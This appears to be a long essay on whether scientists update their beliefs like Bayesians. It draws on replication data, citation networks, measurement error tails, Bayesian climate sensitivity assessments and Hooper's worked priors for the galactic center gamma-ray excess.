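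Repeated confirmation is therefore evidence for a claim, as it would be among Bayesians, but it seems to be weaker evidence than it should be if the papers were conditionally independent. About 60 percent of single-paper claims replicated, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of 1.5 if we treat the robots as always right and start from even odds. Seven independent papers would then give a probability of about 94 percent, but the actual rate for the well-supported claims was about 73 percent, which is what two or three independent papers would give. If the robots get the direction right only three quarters of the time, the seven papers are equivalent to about four independent ones. Selective publication could also make them weaker evidence than seven independent papers.

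Shared authors may account for some of the loss. Danchev and colleagues gave each claim with several papers a social independence score, from 0 if the papers all have the same authors to 1 if they have no authors in common. Moving from the lowest score in the sample to the highest multiplied the odds of replication by 6.31 (95% interval 4.07 to 9.79), which would raise a 50 percent chance of replicating to 86 percent. Among claims with many supporting papers, those from independent teams had a 55 percent higher predicted probability of replicating than those from a few overlapping teams.

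Papers that shared an author agreed about the direction of an effect 98.9 percent of the time, while papers from independent teams agreed 88.9 percent of the time. Overlapping teams contradicted each other about a tenth as often, although their claims were less likely to replicate. This pattern would arise among Bayesians who shared a faulty method, or among researchers who didn't want to contradict their own earlier papers, but not among independent Bayesian observers.

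The study can't fully separate these explanations. When Danchev and colleagues put all their measures into one model, the amount of support and the dominance of a few authors accounted for most of the effect of shared authors, methods and references. Cause and effect could also be reversed, since a strong and easily seen effect may attract more independent teams.

An earlier preprint, *Centralized "big science" communities more likely generate non-replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2018), gave the same odds ratios and nearly identical replication figures. The published title is rightly more cautious, because the data concern overlapping groups of authors, not giant projects such as the Human Genome Project.

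Readers make this problem worse if they count seven papers from one laboratory as seven separate confirmations. Glaeser and Sunstein (2007) call people who make this kind of mistake "Credulous Bayesians".

Belikov, Rzhetsky and Evans (2020), in *Detecting signal from science*, tried to correct for it. They used published claims about how one gene affects another, including some from GeneWays, and again checked them against LINCS L1000. They estimated the probability that each claim was correct, based on who had made it and how it fitted with other claims, and then used Bayes' theorem to combine the claims about each pair of genes.

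Given one correct and one incorrect claim about the direction of a real effect, their best model ranked the correct one higher 77 percent of the time. Claims were more likely to be correct if several communities of researchers supported them, and less likely if one community dominated the support. Publication in a top journal didn't help predict which claims were correct, although Danchev and colleagues had found that claims from prominent journals replicated more often, so it remains unclear whether prestige is a useful signal. The model was much worse at predicting whether there was any consistent effect, scoring 58 percent where guessing would give 50.

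Belikov and colleagues point out that researchers are more likely to publish the hundredth paper on a popular interaction than the second on an unpopular one. In the drug–gene data, 89 percent of claims appeared in only one paper. A community of Bayesians who wanted to learn as much as possible would spread its experiments more evenly, because a second result usually changes beliefs far more than a hundredth. Careers and funding are an obvious explanation, since a scientist may do better by working on a gene that many colleagues care about.

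### Consensus in citation networks

Scientists also show that they accept a claim by no longer arguing about it. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman looked for this in citation patterns. They measured modularity, which is how strongly a network divides into groups. Suppose two equally large camps make 100 citations in total. If scientists cited papers without regard to camp, about 50 of the citations would be to papers from the same camp. If 90 are, the modularity is 0.90 − 0.50, or 0.40, and if 50 are, it is zero.

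According to Grantome's record of the project, the researchers found that internal divisions became less important to the network as consensus formed. They studied six claims that scientists now treat as facts, including that smoking causes cancer and that coffee doesn't. They then applied the method to disputes over mobile phones and cancer, and over vaccines and autism.

Shwed and Bearman's *Symmetry Is Beautiful* describes different patterns in three literatures. Climate research followed a spiral, in which answers quickly raised new questions. Smoking research in the 1950s was cyclical, returning to old questions. Research on vaccines and autism was flat, because scientists were responding to irrelevant criticism from outside. As the vaccine research shows, the number of papers on a question can be a misleading sign of real doubt.

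Merging of opinions should make the camps in a citation network less distinct, but so would conformity. The French physicists who believed in N-rays could have produced a unified network. Shwed and Bearman also replied to critics who objected that their method doesn't distinguish positive citations from negative ones. Two camps that constantly cited each other's work to attack it would look united.

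Modularity can also change for reasons unrelated to agreement. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* followed two HIV/AIDS journals from 1988 to 2008. Their networks generally became more divided, but modularity fell sharply in the late 1990s, after the journals began labeling articles by discipline. Researchers are unlikely to have suddenly come to agree then. A better test of Bayesian updating would date the main pieces of evidence in advance and check whether divisions shrink after strong results but not after weak ones.

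### After a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this idea in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They identified 452 eminent researchers who died while still active, at a median age of 61. They defined the small fields these researchers had worked in by the topics of articles, then compared each field with similar ones whose eminent researchers had survived.

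After a star scientist's death, former collaborators published less in the field and other scientists published more. In an earlier working paper, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that the increase among non-collaborators averaged 8.6 percent. The newcomers mostly came from outside the field and drew on a different body of research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

A researcher's death is not evidence about how cells work, so a community of Bayesians should not change its opinion of a theory because of it. But Azoulay and colleagues counted papers and grants, which don't directly measure belief. An outsider might have thought for years that a star researcher was wrong, but started working on the problem only when she no longer had to face him. The published literature would then shift even though nobody had changed their mind.

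Azoulay and colleagues favor an explanation along these lines. They found little sign that stars had used their control over funding or journals to keep people out. The prospect of challenging a famous scientist seems to have been enough to deter outsiders, and most of the new entry occurred in fields that had lost an especially accomplished star. Collaborators could still limit entry, particularly if the field was tight-knit or they influenced funding and publication.

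These findings count more against the theorems about shared evidence than against the idea that individual scientists update, because the theorems need a steady supply of evidence and some of the evidence here arrived only after a prominent scientist died. They also give only limited support to Planck. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier studies of revolutionary theories found little evidence that established scientists accept them more slowly than novices do.

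### Error bars on the constants of nature

Physicists usually publish a measurement with an error bar, and readers can use the two to work out a likelihood for each possible true value. Physicists have measured the same constants many times, so later results provide a check on those likelihoods. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff examined this record in 1986 and found that physicists had been overconfident.

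*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2017) analyzes 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, Bailey divided the difference between them by their combined uncertainty. If the error bars were accurate and the errors followed a normal distribution, only 4.6 percent of pairs would differ by more than twice their combined uncertainty.

| Share of pairs that differ by more than | 2 units | 3 units | 5 units | 10 units |
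|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Medicine | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 23% | 12% | 4.2% |
| Normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% | practically none |

Among the physical constants, a disagreement of more than 5 units should occur in about one in two million pairs if errors were normally distributed, but it occurred in about one in 13. Wider error bars alone wouldn't fix this, because only large errors are more common than the error bars imply. Small errors are not, and in physics they may be less common. Bailey found that Student's *t*-distribution, which allows for many more extreme errors, fitted far better.

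This matters a great deal for Bayesian updating. Suppose a measurement lands exactly on one theory's prediction and *z* error bars away from its rival's. The Bayes factor in favor of the first theory is

$$\text{normal errors: } e^{z^2/2}\qquad\qquad \text{Student's } t \text{ with 2 degrees of freedom: }\left(1+\frac{z^2}{2}\right)^{3/2}$$

The second formula roughly matches the shape of the errors in the constants.

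| Distance from the rival's prediction | Normal errors | Student's *t* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 error bars | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 90 | 13 |
| 5 | 270,000 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 × 10²¹ | 360 |

A reader who takes a 5-unit result at face value would abandon almost any prior, but one who knows the record of past measurements would change her mind much less. An outside observer might call her stubborn even though she was using a better likelihood.

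A community of Bayesians should eventually learn from its mistakes to publish likelihoods with heavier tails. Scientists show little sign of having done so. When Bailey removed measurements made before 2000, the tails were just as heavy for most kinds of data.

Overconfidence is one explanation for large errors in published measurements, and a team may also gain prestige by reporting a small uncertainty. Bailey puts more weight on faults that even careful people miss. At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a ring that held samples in place slipped slowly over 35 years and spoiled several measurements of radioactive half-lives. A German team's value for Newton's gravitational constant was 50 standard uncertainties from the accepted one, and finding the cause took eight years. Selective publication can't explain such large errors, because scientists would have to hide millions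 of studies to produce one false result of 5 standard uncertainties by chance.

Imitation may even make the published record look more reliable than it is. In physics, Bailey found that two measurements were more likely to agree if scientists had published them close together in time. Shared methods could cause this, but so could expectations. A team will search hard for a mistake if its value is surprising, but may stop looking once it gets the accepted value. Each decision seems reasonable, yet together they bias new results towards old ones. Extreme disagreements were most common when laboratories measured the same sample without knowing the expected answer or one another's results.

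The tails also bear on whether shared evidence must lead people to agree. The errors in Bailey's data become rarer only as a power of their size, a decline slow enough to allow lasting disagreement in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. A physicist who used this record to judge how far an unknown fault might shift an instrument's readings would therefore have the kind of doubt that can keep her from fully agreeing with a colleague, even when they share the same evidence.

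Careful cooperation can make extreme disagreements between laboratories much rarer. Six experienced national laboratories that regularly compared their measurements of standards such as length and mass had very few, although they did no better than others at chemical analysis. But laboratories that share methods can share a bias. When scientists working to redefine the kilogram developed a new way to count the atoms in a silicon crystal, they found inconsistencies with earlier measurements made by a different method.

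## Sciences that combine evidence by explicit Bayesian calculation

In a few fields, scientists write down a prior and a likelihood for each body of evidence, multiply them, and publish the posterior, instead of leaving the updating to each reader. One example is climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. A 1979 report put it between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and in 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave the same range.

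Different kinds of evidence about climate sensitivity disagreed. Around 2013, estimates based on observed warming were about 2°C, according to Carbon Brief's *Why low-end climate sensitivity can now be ruled out*, while climate models and knowledge of physical processes favored the upper end of the range. In 2020, Sherwood, Webb and colleagues combined all this evidence in a single Bayesian calculation in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*. The team had 25 members, and they note that individual scientists generally understand only one or a few of the lines of evidence fully.

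### Three likelihoods for one number

The calculation centers on the feedback parameter λ, which measures how the Earth's heat balance changes with each degree of warming. It is negative because a warmer planet sends more heat into space. If doubled carbon dioxide adds *F* watts of heating per square meter, the sensitivity is

$$S=-\frac{F}{\lambda}$$

The team put *F* at about 4, so a λ of −1.3 means a sensitivity of 3.1°C.

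They had three lines of evidence about λ. The first adds up separate physical feedbacks, such as changes in clouds and water vapor. The second compares the warming since the nineteenth century with the heating that caused it. The third uses past climates, including the last ice age, when the Earth was about 5°C colder and received about 8.4 watts per square meter less heating.

Marvel and Webb, who both worked on the 2020 assessment, show in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* (2025) how to use the ice age to calculate the likelihood of each value of λ. Nobody knows the cooling or the lost heating exactly, so they plot the plausible pairs of values as a cloud of probability. Each value of λ corresponds to a straight line through this plot, and its likelihood is the amount of probability along that line. The line with the highest likelihood has a slope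 of about 8.4/5, which makes λ about −1.7.

But the ice age and the past century may differ from the warming to come. Warming so far has been weak in the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean, where it would do most to amplify itself, and scientists expect this pattern to reverse. The team also assumed that colder climates are somewhat less sensitive. The table converts the central values into approximate sensitivities:

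| Line of evidence | Sensitivity before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Physical processes | 3.1°C | no correction |
| Warming since the nineteenth century | 2.6°C | 4.0°C |
| Last ice age | 2.4°C | 2.8°C |

The correction to recent warming is larger than the disagreement between the uncorrected lines of evidence. As Marvel and Webb acknowledge, the team based it on the temperature data set that produces the largest correction, so the correction may be too large and its uncertainty range too narrow.

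If the three lines are conditionally independent, their likelihoods multiply:

$$P(\lambda\mid\text{all evidence})\;\propto\;P(\lambda)\times P(\text{processes}\mid\lambda)\times P(\text{recent warming}\mid\lambda)\times P(\text{past climates}\mid\lambda)$$

For the prior, the team treated every λ from −10 to 10 as equally likely, which favors lower sensitivities. Sensitivities from 2 to 4°C correspond to λ between −2 and −1, while those from 4 to 8°C correspond to λ between −1 and −0.5, a range half as wide. The prior therefore makes 4 to 8°C half as probable as 2 to 4°C. The team also tried a prior that treats all sensitivities as equally likely, which makes 4 to 8°C twice as probable as 2 to 4°C.

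The main calculation gave a 66 percent range of 2.6 to 3.9°C and a 90 percent range of 2.3 to 4.7°C. The team then varied the assumptions and tested the effect of removing an entire line of evidence. In all the tests they considered plausible, the 66 percent range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, treats this wider range as the main result and notes that it is only slightly narrower than the range of 2.0 to 4.5°C in an earlier IPCC report. So most of the apparent gain in precision depends on accepting the main calculation's assumptions.

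### Are the lines measuring the same thing?

Sherwood and colleagues judged the three lines of evidence largely independent, but they used climate models to help interpret all three and warned that an error in the models could shift several lines in the same direction. Uneven scrutiny is a subtler risk. Scientists worked for years to find out why the lines disagreed, and the corrections they found brought some of them closer together. That is good science, but a line that had agreed from the start might have been checked less carefully.

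Multiplying likelihoods can also hide a disagreement. Suppose one line of evidence gives a sensitivity of 2 ± 0.3°C and another gives 4 ± 0.3°C, both with normal errors. The product is 3 ± 0.2°C, just as precise as if both had given 3°C, although each line makes 3°C very unlikely. Marvel and Webb call this the "Twin Peaks" problem. With likelihoods of other shapes, a smaller overlap can even make the combined estimate more precise.

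Their remedy is to compare two models of the evidence, one in which the ice-age feedback is the same as today's and one in which it can differ. If the lines of evidence agree better under the second model, that model becomes more probable. With the 2020 team's figures for the ice age, the Bayes factor is 1.33 in favor of a difference, and with another study's figures it is 0.93. Both factors are too close to 1 to matter much, so scientists still have to judge from physics whether the two lines of evidence measure the same thing.

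### Similar equations and a different answer

The independent researcher Nicholas Lewis published a reanalysis in 2022. *Addressing misconceptions about Climate Sensitivity research* (Lewis 2025) gives the result as a median of 2.16°C and a 66 percent range of 1.75 to 2.7°C, which barely overlaps with the original range.

He disputed the statistics as well as the inputs. He thought the team had miscalculated some likelihoods, and he replaced their hand-picked prior with one computed from the structure of the data, so that a 90 percent range should contain the truth about 90 percent of the time. But with the team's inputs, these changes raised the median slightly, to 3.23°C. The whole drop to 2.16°C came from the new inputs, which included weaker cloud feedback, a smaller correction to recent warming and a different conversion between heating and sensitivity.

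In this dispute, the likelihoods mattered a great deal and the prior hardly mattered, although people often attack Bayesian methods because the prior is subjective. Ana and Ben, the two researchers at the lake, had the same kind of problem, since they disagreed about what their readings meant.

Steven Sherwood and a co-author, Forest, challenged the reanalysis in 2024. Lewis (2025), in *Comment on "Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?"*, replied that they had misdescribed it and that the errors he found were real. Because both sides published their inputs, an outsider can see which numbers they dispute, but can't use Bayes' theorem to determine which are right.

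In its Sixth Assessment Report of 2021, the IPCC drew on the 2020 calculation but set its own range by expert assessment, based partly on how well each line of evidence supported the range by itself. It had only "medium confidence" in the upper end, largely because the lines of evidence didn't all support the same limit.

| Source | Central estimate | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2013 | – | 1.5–4.5°C | – |
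| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 3.1°C | 2.6–3.9°C | 2.3–4.7°C |
| IPCC, 2021 | 3°C | 2.5–4.0°C | 2.0–5.0°C |
| Lewis's reanalysis, 2022 | 2.16°C | 1.75–2.7°C | 1.55–3.2°C |

Assessing each line of evidence separately misses their combined strength. If three independent lines each reduce the odds of a sensitivity of 5°C relative to 3°C by a factor of three, no single line rules out 5°C, but together they reduce its odds by a factor of 27. The IPCC's approach is safer, however, if the lines share an error. Its 90 percent range is a little wider than the 2020 team's, and the team had itself advised caution about ranges given at such a high confidence level.

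### A later team changes one likelihood

An explicit calculation makes it easy for someone else to change one part. In *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates*, Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2024) reused the 2020 team's published code and changed only the likelihood for the ice-age evidence. They ran five atmospheric models with up to four reconstructions of ice-age sea temperatures. Ice sheets had cooled the northern oceans especially strongly, in regions where cooling tends to reinforce itself. The ice-age climate was therefore more sensitive than today's, whereas the 2020 team had assumed it was less so.

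Reversing the direction of this correction lowered the combined estimate by about half a degree. But Cooper and colleagues also used newer evidence that the ice age was about 6°C colder than the preindustrial climate, rather than 5°C, which raised the estimate. The final median was 2.9°C, with a 66 percent range of 2.4 to 3.5°C. With the prior that treats all sensitivities as equally likely, the median was 3.1°C. Cooper and colleagues note that nobody can revise the IPCC's range in this way, because the IPCC didn't produce it by a calculation. They continued their work on past climates in *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming* (2026).

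This is probably the closest thing in science to a community that updates in public, though it isn't quite updating by Bayes' theorem. Cooper and colleagues had changed their minds about what the old evidence meant, so they replaced an old likelihood with a better one rather than multiplying the old posterior by a new likelihood. Three of the 14 had also worked on the 2020 assessment, so the two teams weren't entirely separate.

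### What to do with experts who disagree

Marvel and Webb want future assessments to ask each expert for a prior. The organizers would average these priors with equal weights and then apply the shared evidence. In one of their examples, two experts start with different views of λ but nearly agree after seeing the evidence. A third is almost certain that λ is near −3, which would mean a sensitivity of only 1.3°C, and he hardly changes his view.

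Marvel and Webb multiply each expert's weight by the probability that expert's prior gave the evidence. The stubborn third expert's prior made the evidence very improbable, so his weight becomes tiny, whereas an ordinary average would leave his influence unchanged.

This also fixes the problem that a plain average of opinions moves too slowly. After the first result, the agnostic's weight would rise to 0.66 because she predicted it better than the skeptic, and their weighted average would be the correct 0.51 instead of 0.39.

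If the shared likelihood is wrong, however, the procedure will reduce the influence of an expert who was right. Marvel and Webb also recommend that the organizers choose the model, and the priors for how to combine published studies. That would make an assessment more orderly, but it would give someone like Lewis, who mostly disputes the inputs, few chances to object.

The experts needn't regard these numbers as personal beliefs. One *Review of "Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity"* (2024) urged Marvel and Webb to drop their subjective language and said the equations and results could stay the same. A field can therefore publish a Bayesian posterior without showing that its members think like Bayesians.

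### One experiment's posterior as the next one's prior

Replication research offers a simpler kind of chain. The main example in *Replication Bayes factors from evidence updating* (Ly, Etz and colleagues, 2018) is a study of whether great apes understand that others can hold false beliefs. Apes watched a person who wrongly believed that an object was in a certain place. If the apes understood this, they should have looked first where the person would search. In the first experiment, 30 apes looked at one or both of the two possible places, and 20 of them looked first where the person would search.

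Under one hypothesis, the apes were guessing, so the true rate is one half. Under the other, the rate could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, so every count from 0 to 30 has the same probability, 1/31 or 3.2 percent. Guessing would produce exactly 20 with a probability of 2.8 percent. The Bayes factor is 1.15 in favor of the second hypothesis, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about which hypothesis is true.

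If the apes weren't guessing, the posterior for the rate after the first experiment is concentrated around two thirds. Ly and colleagues use it as the prior for the second experiment, in which 17 of 22 apes looked at the expected place first. This result had a probability of about 10 percent under the updated hypothesis and 0.6 percent under guessing. The ratio, 16.4, is the replication Bayes factor. Multiplying it by the first experiment's Bayes factor, 1.15, gives about 19, the same as a single analysis of all 52 looks.

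Analyzing the second experiment alone, with the flat prior, would give a Bayes factor of only 6.9. Multiplying that by 1.15 gives 8, which is wrong. The results are independent if we know the exact rate, but not if we know only that the rate isn't one half, because then the first result helps predict the second. Multiplying the Bayes factors from two papers can therefore give the wrong answer even when the experiments were run independently.

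Using the first study to set the prior also makes the choice of original prior matter less. A researcher might have allowed only rates above one half, since nobody expected the apes to prefer the wrong place. The first Bayes factor would then have nearly doubled, to 2.2, but the replication Bayes factor would have stayed almost the same, at about 17.

The apes aren't a good example of one team learning from another, though. The same team ran both experiments, and 29 of the 30 apes it tested in the second had taken part in the first. Ly and colleagues also work through two findings that other researchers tried to replicate:

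| Claim | Original study | Replication | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apes anticipate actions based on false beliefs | 1.15 | 16.4 | 19 |
| People putt better with a "lucky" golf ball | 1.8 | 0.175 | 0.32 |
| People judge more valuable things to be rarer | 2.9 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The original studies of golf and rarity both had statistically significant results, but their Bayes factors were below 3. The replications favored no effect by factors of about 6 and 10.

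All this assumes that the replication is close to the original. If every participant in a replication reacts 150 milliseconds more slowly, pooling the raw data adds spurious variation and can make a successful replication look like a failure. The method can also count a replication as support for the original claim when the result points strongly in the opposite direction. Ly and colleagues avoid this by specifying the direction in advance.

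### Averaging over different models of the literature

Anyone who combines many studies has to decide how far they measure the same thing. A fixed-effect model assumes that all the studies estimate one true value and differ only by chance. A random-effects model allows each study to have its own true value, scattered around an overall mean. Marvel and Webb applied both models to 33 estimates of how much colder the last ice age was, which range from 2.7 to 7.2°C.

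The fixed-effect model gave a 90 percent range of 4.5 to 4.8°C, and the random-effects model gave 4.8 to 5.9°C. Much of the difference comes from one estimate, which puts the cooling at 3.58 ± 0.12°C. Among the ten estimates with error bars, it would get 48 percent of the weight in a fixed-effect average just because its error bar is the smallest. Published error bars are often too small, so the random-effects model is much easier to believe. But neither model accounts for overlap between the estimates. The list includes the 2020 team's own synthesis, which presumably drew on some of the earlier studies on the list.

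Bayesian model averaging uses several models instead of picking one. Each model gets a prior probability, the evidence updates it, and the final answer is an average of the models' answers weighted by their posteriors. In Marvel and Webb's comparison of ice-age feedbacks, the Bayes factor of 1.33 would turn equal priors into weights of 57 and 43 percent.

Their calculation doesn't consider publication bias, but the same approach can include it. In psychology and medicine, a Bayesian model-averaged meta-analysis can weigh models in which journals print everything against models in which they hold back some negative results. Suppose a reader finds ten published studies of an effect, seven of them significant. A study has a 50 percent chance of a significant result if the effect is real and a 5 percent chance if it isn't. In the models with bias, journals print only a tenth of the nonsignificant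 results. All four models start at 25 percent:

| Model | Chance that a published study is significant | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Real effect, no bias | 50% | 64% |
| Real effect, bias | 91% | 25% |
| No effect, bias | 34% | 11% |
| No effect, no bias | 5% | practically zero |

The Bayes factor in favor of the effect is about 8 with the two bias models and would be about 1.5 million without them. The published studies lower the probability of bias from 50 to 36 percent, but a moderate chance of bias is enough to cancel nearly all the evidence for the effect. Even a reader who started with a 5 percent probability of bias would get a Bayes factor of only about 116.

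Model averaging is clearly better than ignoring publication bias, but it covers only the models the analyst includes. Here, the analyst had to assume what fraction of negative results the journals left unpublished, and her models did not account for p-hacking.

### How unusual these calculations are

There seem to be no figures on how often scientific communities combine their evidence in this way. The Bayesian astronomers Girolami describes analyze data sets, which is much more common than combining a whole field's evidence into one posterior.

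The history of climate sensitivity suggests that the second practice is rare. Researchers had for years made Bayesian estimates from one or two lines of evidence, but Sherwood and colleagues note that the latest reviews of all three lines hadn't tried to calculate a formal probability distribution. According to Marvel and Webb, nearly all earlier assessments, including their own from 2020, didn't make clear how the experts had settled their disagreements. Climate sensitivity is also an unusually favorable case, because everyone is trying to estimate the same number and the basic equation is simple. Likelihoods would be much harder to write down for a dispute about the causes of depression, where researchers don't agree on what each theory predicts.

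## The argument for stating priors in public

Individual scientists could publish their priors even in a field that never combines its evidence in one calculation. Hooper thinks they should, largely because some colleagues' opinions stay the same whatever the data. He suspects these colleagues have a gut feeling about the answer and, when evidence goes against it, unconsciously change their prior until the calculation gives the result they wanted.

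Suppose a physicist thinks a theory has a 50 percent chance of being true, and an experiment then produces a result with a Bayes factor of 4 against it. She should drop to 20 percent. Instead she says the chance is still 50 percent, because the theory was always quite plausible. That would be right only if she had started at 80 percent. If she never stated her prior, nobody can show that she has changed it, and she may not realize that she has.

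The argument for publishing priors goes roughly like this:

1. Scientists' priors affect their conclusions whether or not anyone mentions them.
2. A scientist can adjust an unstated prior after seeing the evidence, and so protect a conclusion she likes.
3. She can't do this with a prior she has already published.
4. Other people can criticize a published prior or use it in their own reasoning.
5. So scientists should publish their priors.

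In *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, Gelman and Hennig (2017) say that personal judgment, not just prior opinion, enters almost everywhere in an analysis. They list seven kinds of outside information that statisticians use, such as which variables to adjust for and how to treat outliers, and only one of the seven is usually called prior information. They want researchers to leave a "paper trail" from their assumptions to their conclusions. This supports Hooper's case for openness, but it also suggests that researchers should be open about much more than the prior.

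The claim about adjusting priors afterward is a guess about psychology, as Hooper acknowledges. The psychologists in McDiarmid's study gave numerical priors and still updated their beliefs too little when asked again a year or more later, although McDiarmid hadn't reminded them of their earlier answers. Nobody seems to have tested whether publishing their priors would have made them update more.

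The physicist who published a prior of 50 percent can still avoid updating it by saying that the experiment was sloppy and that its Bayes factor was really 1. But she now has to say this openly, and her colleagues can ask what was wrong with the experiment.

### Gamma rays from the center of the galaxy

Hooper applies his advice to a puzzle he has worked on since its discovery. The Fermi space telescope records more gamma rays from around the center of the Milky Way than known sources explain. The excess might come from dark matter particles annihilating one another, or from a large population of millisecond pulsars, which are old, rapidly spinning stars too faint for the telescope to pick out individually.

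His priors, as he remembers them from about 2008, were these:

- a probability of 0.4 that dark matter is mostly a thermal relic, a particle left over from the heat of the early universe;
- if so, 0.2 that the particle's mass is between 10 and 100 GeV (a proton's is about 1 GeV);
- if so, 0.7 that the particles annihilate at about the rate that would leave the right amount of dark matter today;
- 0.2 that the inner galaxy has enough pulsars to produce such a signal, and if so, 0.5 that they are spread out in the right way.

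Multiplying gives 5.6 percent for a dark matter signal and 10 percent for a pulsar signal. Both explanations predicted what the telescope saw, and Hooper put the chance of seeing it without either signal at about zero. The probabilities therefore became 36 percent for dark matter and 64 percent for pulsars.

He had also made predictions around 2013. If dark matter was responsible, he gave a 0.7 probability that underground detectors would find it by 2023. If pulsars were responsible, he gave 0.7 that Fermi would detect at least several of the brightest ones by then, and 0.7 that astronomers would find about a thousand bright X-ray binaries, the pairs of stars from which such pulsars form. None of this happened. The probability of these failures was 0.3 if the cause was dark matter and 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3) if it was pulsars, so his probability for dark matter rose to 65 percent.

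The last piece of evidence was a faint excess of gamma rays from dwarf galaxies, small companions of the Milky Way that contain a lot of dark matter and little else that shines in gamma rays. Hooper gave this a probability of 1 under dark matter and 0.13 under pulsars. In odds, the whole calculation is

$$\frac{0.056}{0.10}\times\frac{0.3}{0.09}\times\frac{1}{0.13}\approx 14$$

or 93 percent for dark matter and 7 percent for pulsars.

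Publishing priors as numbers lets anyone check them. Hooper, for example, says a thermal relic's mass could be anywhere from about 0.001 to 100,000 GeV, which spans eight powers of ten. Masses from 10 to 100 GeV cover one of the eight, so they would get a probability of 12.5 percent if all eight were equally likely. He raised this to 20 percent because masses near the middle have fewer constraints to satisfy. A reader who thinks 20 percent is too high can see exactly which step to change.

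The 0.13 is a mistake, or at least a shortcut. The dwarf-galaxy excess was about 1.5 to 2 standard deviations, and 0.13 is the probability that chance alone would produce a deviation of 1.5 or more in either direction. A likelihood is the probability of the actual result, not of that result and everything more extreme. For a simple measurement with normal errors, a rival hypothesis does best if it predicts the result exactly. Its Bayes factor is then $e^{z^2/2}$, as for the constants of nature, where *z* is the distance in standard deviations from the no-signal prediction. The Bayes factor can therefore be at most 3.1 at 1.5 standard deviations and 7.4 at 2, both below Hooper's 1/0.13, or 7.7. He adds that an excess of 3 standard deviations would take him to 99.8 percent, using a factor of about 330, but the limit there is 90. If dark matter had predicted an excess twice as large as the one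 observed, the result would be equally far from both predictions and the Bayes factor would be 1.

Hooper set his first prior at 0.4, but says he wouldn't have objected much to any value from 0.05 to 0.7. The table shows the results across that range, both with his figure for the dwarf galaxies and with the largest factor that 1.5 standard deviations allows.

| Prior for a thermal relic | After the signal | After the failed searches | After the dwarf galaxies, factor 7.7 | After the dwarf galaxies, factor 3.1 |
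|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7% | 19% | 64% | 42% |
| 0.4 | 36% | 65% | 93% | 85% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 77% | 96% | 91% |

Every physicist whose prior falls in Hooper's acceptable range favors dark matter after updating on his own likelihoods, but with the corrected likelihood, a physicist at the bottom of that range still leans toward pulsars.

For the failed searches, Hooper multiplies 0.3 by 0.3, which also assumes that the missing pulsars and the missing X-ray binaries are conditionally independent. But if pulsars are the cause, some peculiarity in the history of the inner galaxy might explain both absences. In the extreme case, the second absence adds nothing to the first, so its Bayes factor is 1 and the final probability of dark matter is 81 percent instead of 93.

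Hooper wrote these priors down in 2023, about 15 years after the time they describe, and he was one of the two people who first reported the signal. By his own account, people unconsciously rework their priors to reach the answer they like, and these numbers have no safeguard against that. The example therefore shows how to do the arithmetic, but it can't show that stating priors in advance keeps anyone honest.

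### Where the gamma-ray evidence stands in 2026

In September 2026, Gough reported in *Unexplained Gamma-Rays from the Galactic Center Could be from Self-Annihilating Dark Matter* that the source of the gamma rays was still unclear and that dark matter remained a possible explanation.

Hooper expected dwarf galaxies to decide the matter. Circiello, Di Mauro and colleagues (2026), in *Legacy analysis of Milky Way dwarf spheroidal satellite galaxies*, have updated the analysis behind his last step, mainly by modeling the background better. They compared the dwarf galaxies with thousands of blank patches of sky to see how often chance and imperfect background models would produce a similar excess. The result depends on which galaxies they include. The table gives their results for particles that annihilate into bottom quarks. The last two columns show the limit above, calculated from the significance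 that remains after allowing for the search over many masses, and the resulting update to Hooper's 65 percent. These columns are only a rough guide because they treat each result as a simple normal measurement.

| Dwarf galaxies included | Standard deviations at the best mass | After allowing for the search | Largest Bayes factor, roughly | Dark matter at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with well-measured dark matter | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 69% |
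| Also those with estimated dark matter | 2.5 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 87% |
| Also eight special cases | 3.7 | 3.0 | 90 | 99.4% |

The special cases are galaxies close to the plane of the Milky Way or near known radio sources, where other gamma rays are more likely to interfere. Hooper had said that 3 standard deviations would make him quite confident, but he hadn't said which galaxies would count. Only the largest sample reaches his threshold. The choice of sample changes the Bayes factor about 75-fold, while moving his first prior from one end of its range to the other changes the odds only 14-fold.

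In the two larger samples, the best-fit mass is also outside the range of 10 to 100 GeV in his priors, at about 140 and 180 GeV for particles that annihilate into bottom quarks. Circiello and colleagues still find the results compatible with the galactic center signal once they allow for all the uncertainties, and particles that annihilate into tau leptons would fit with a mass of 10 to 40 GeV.

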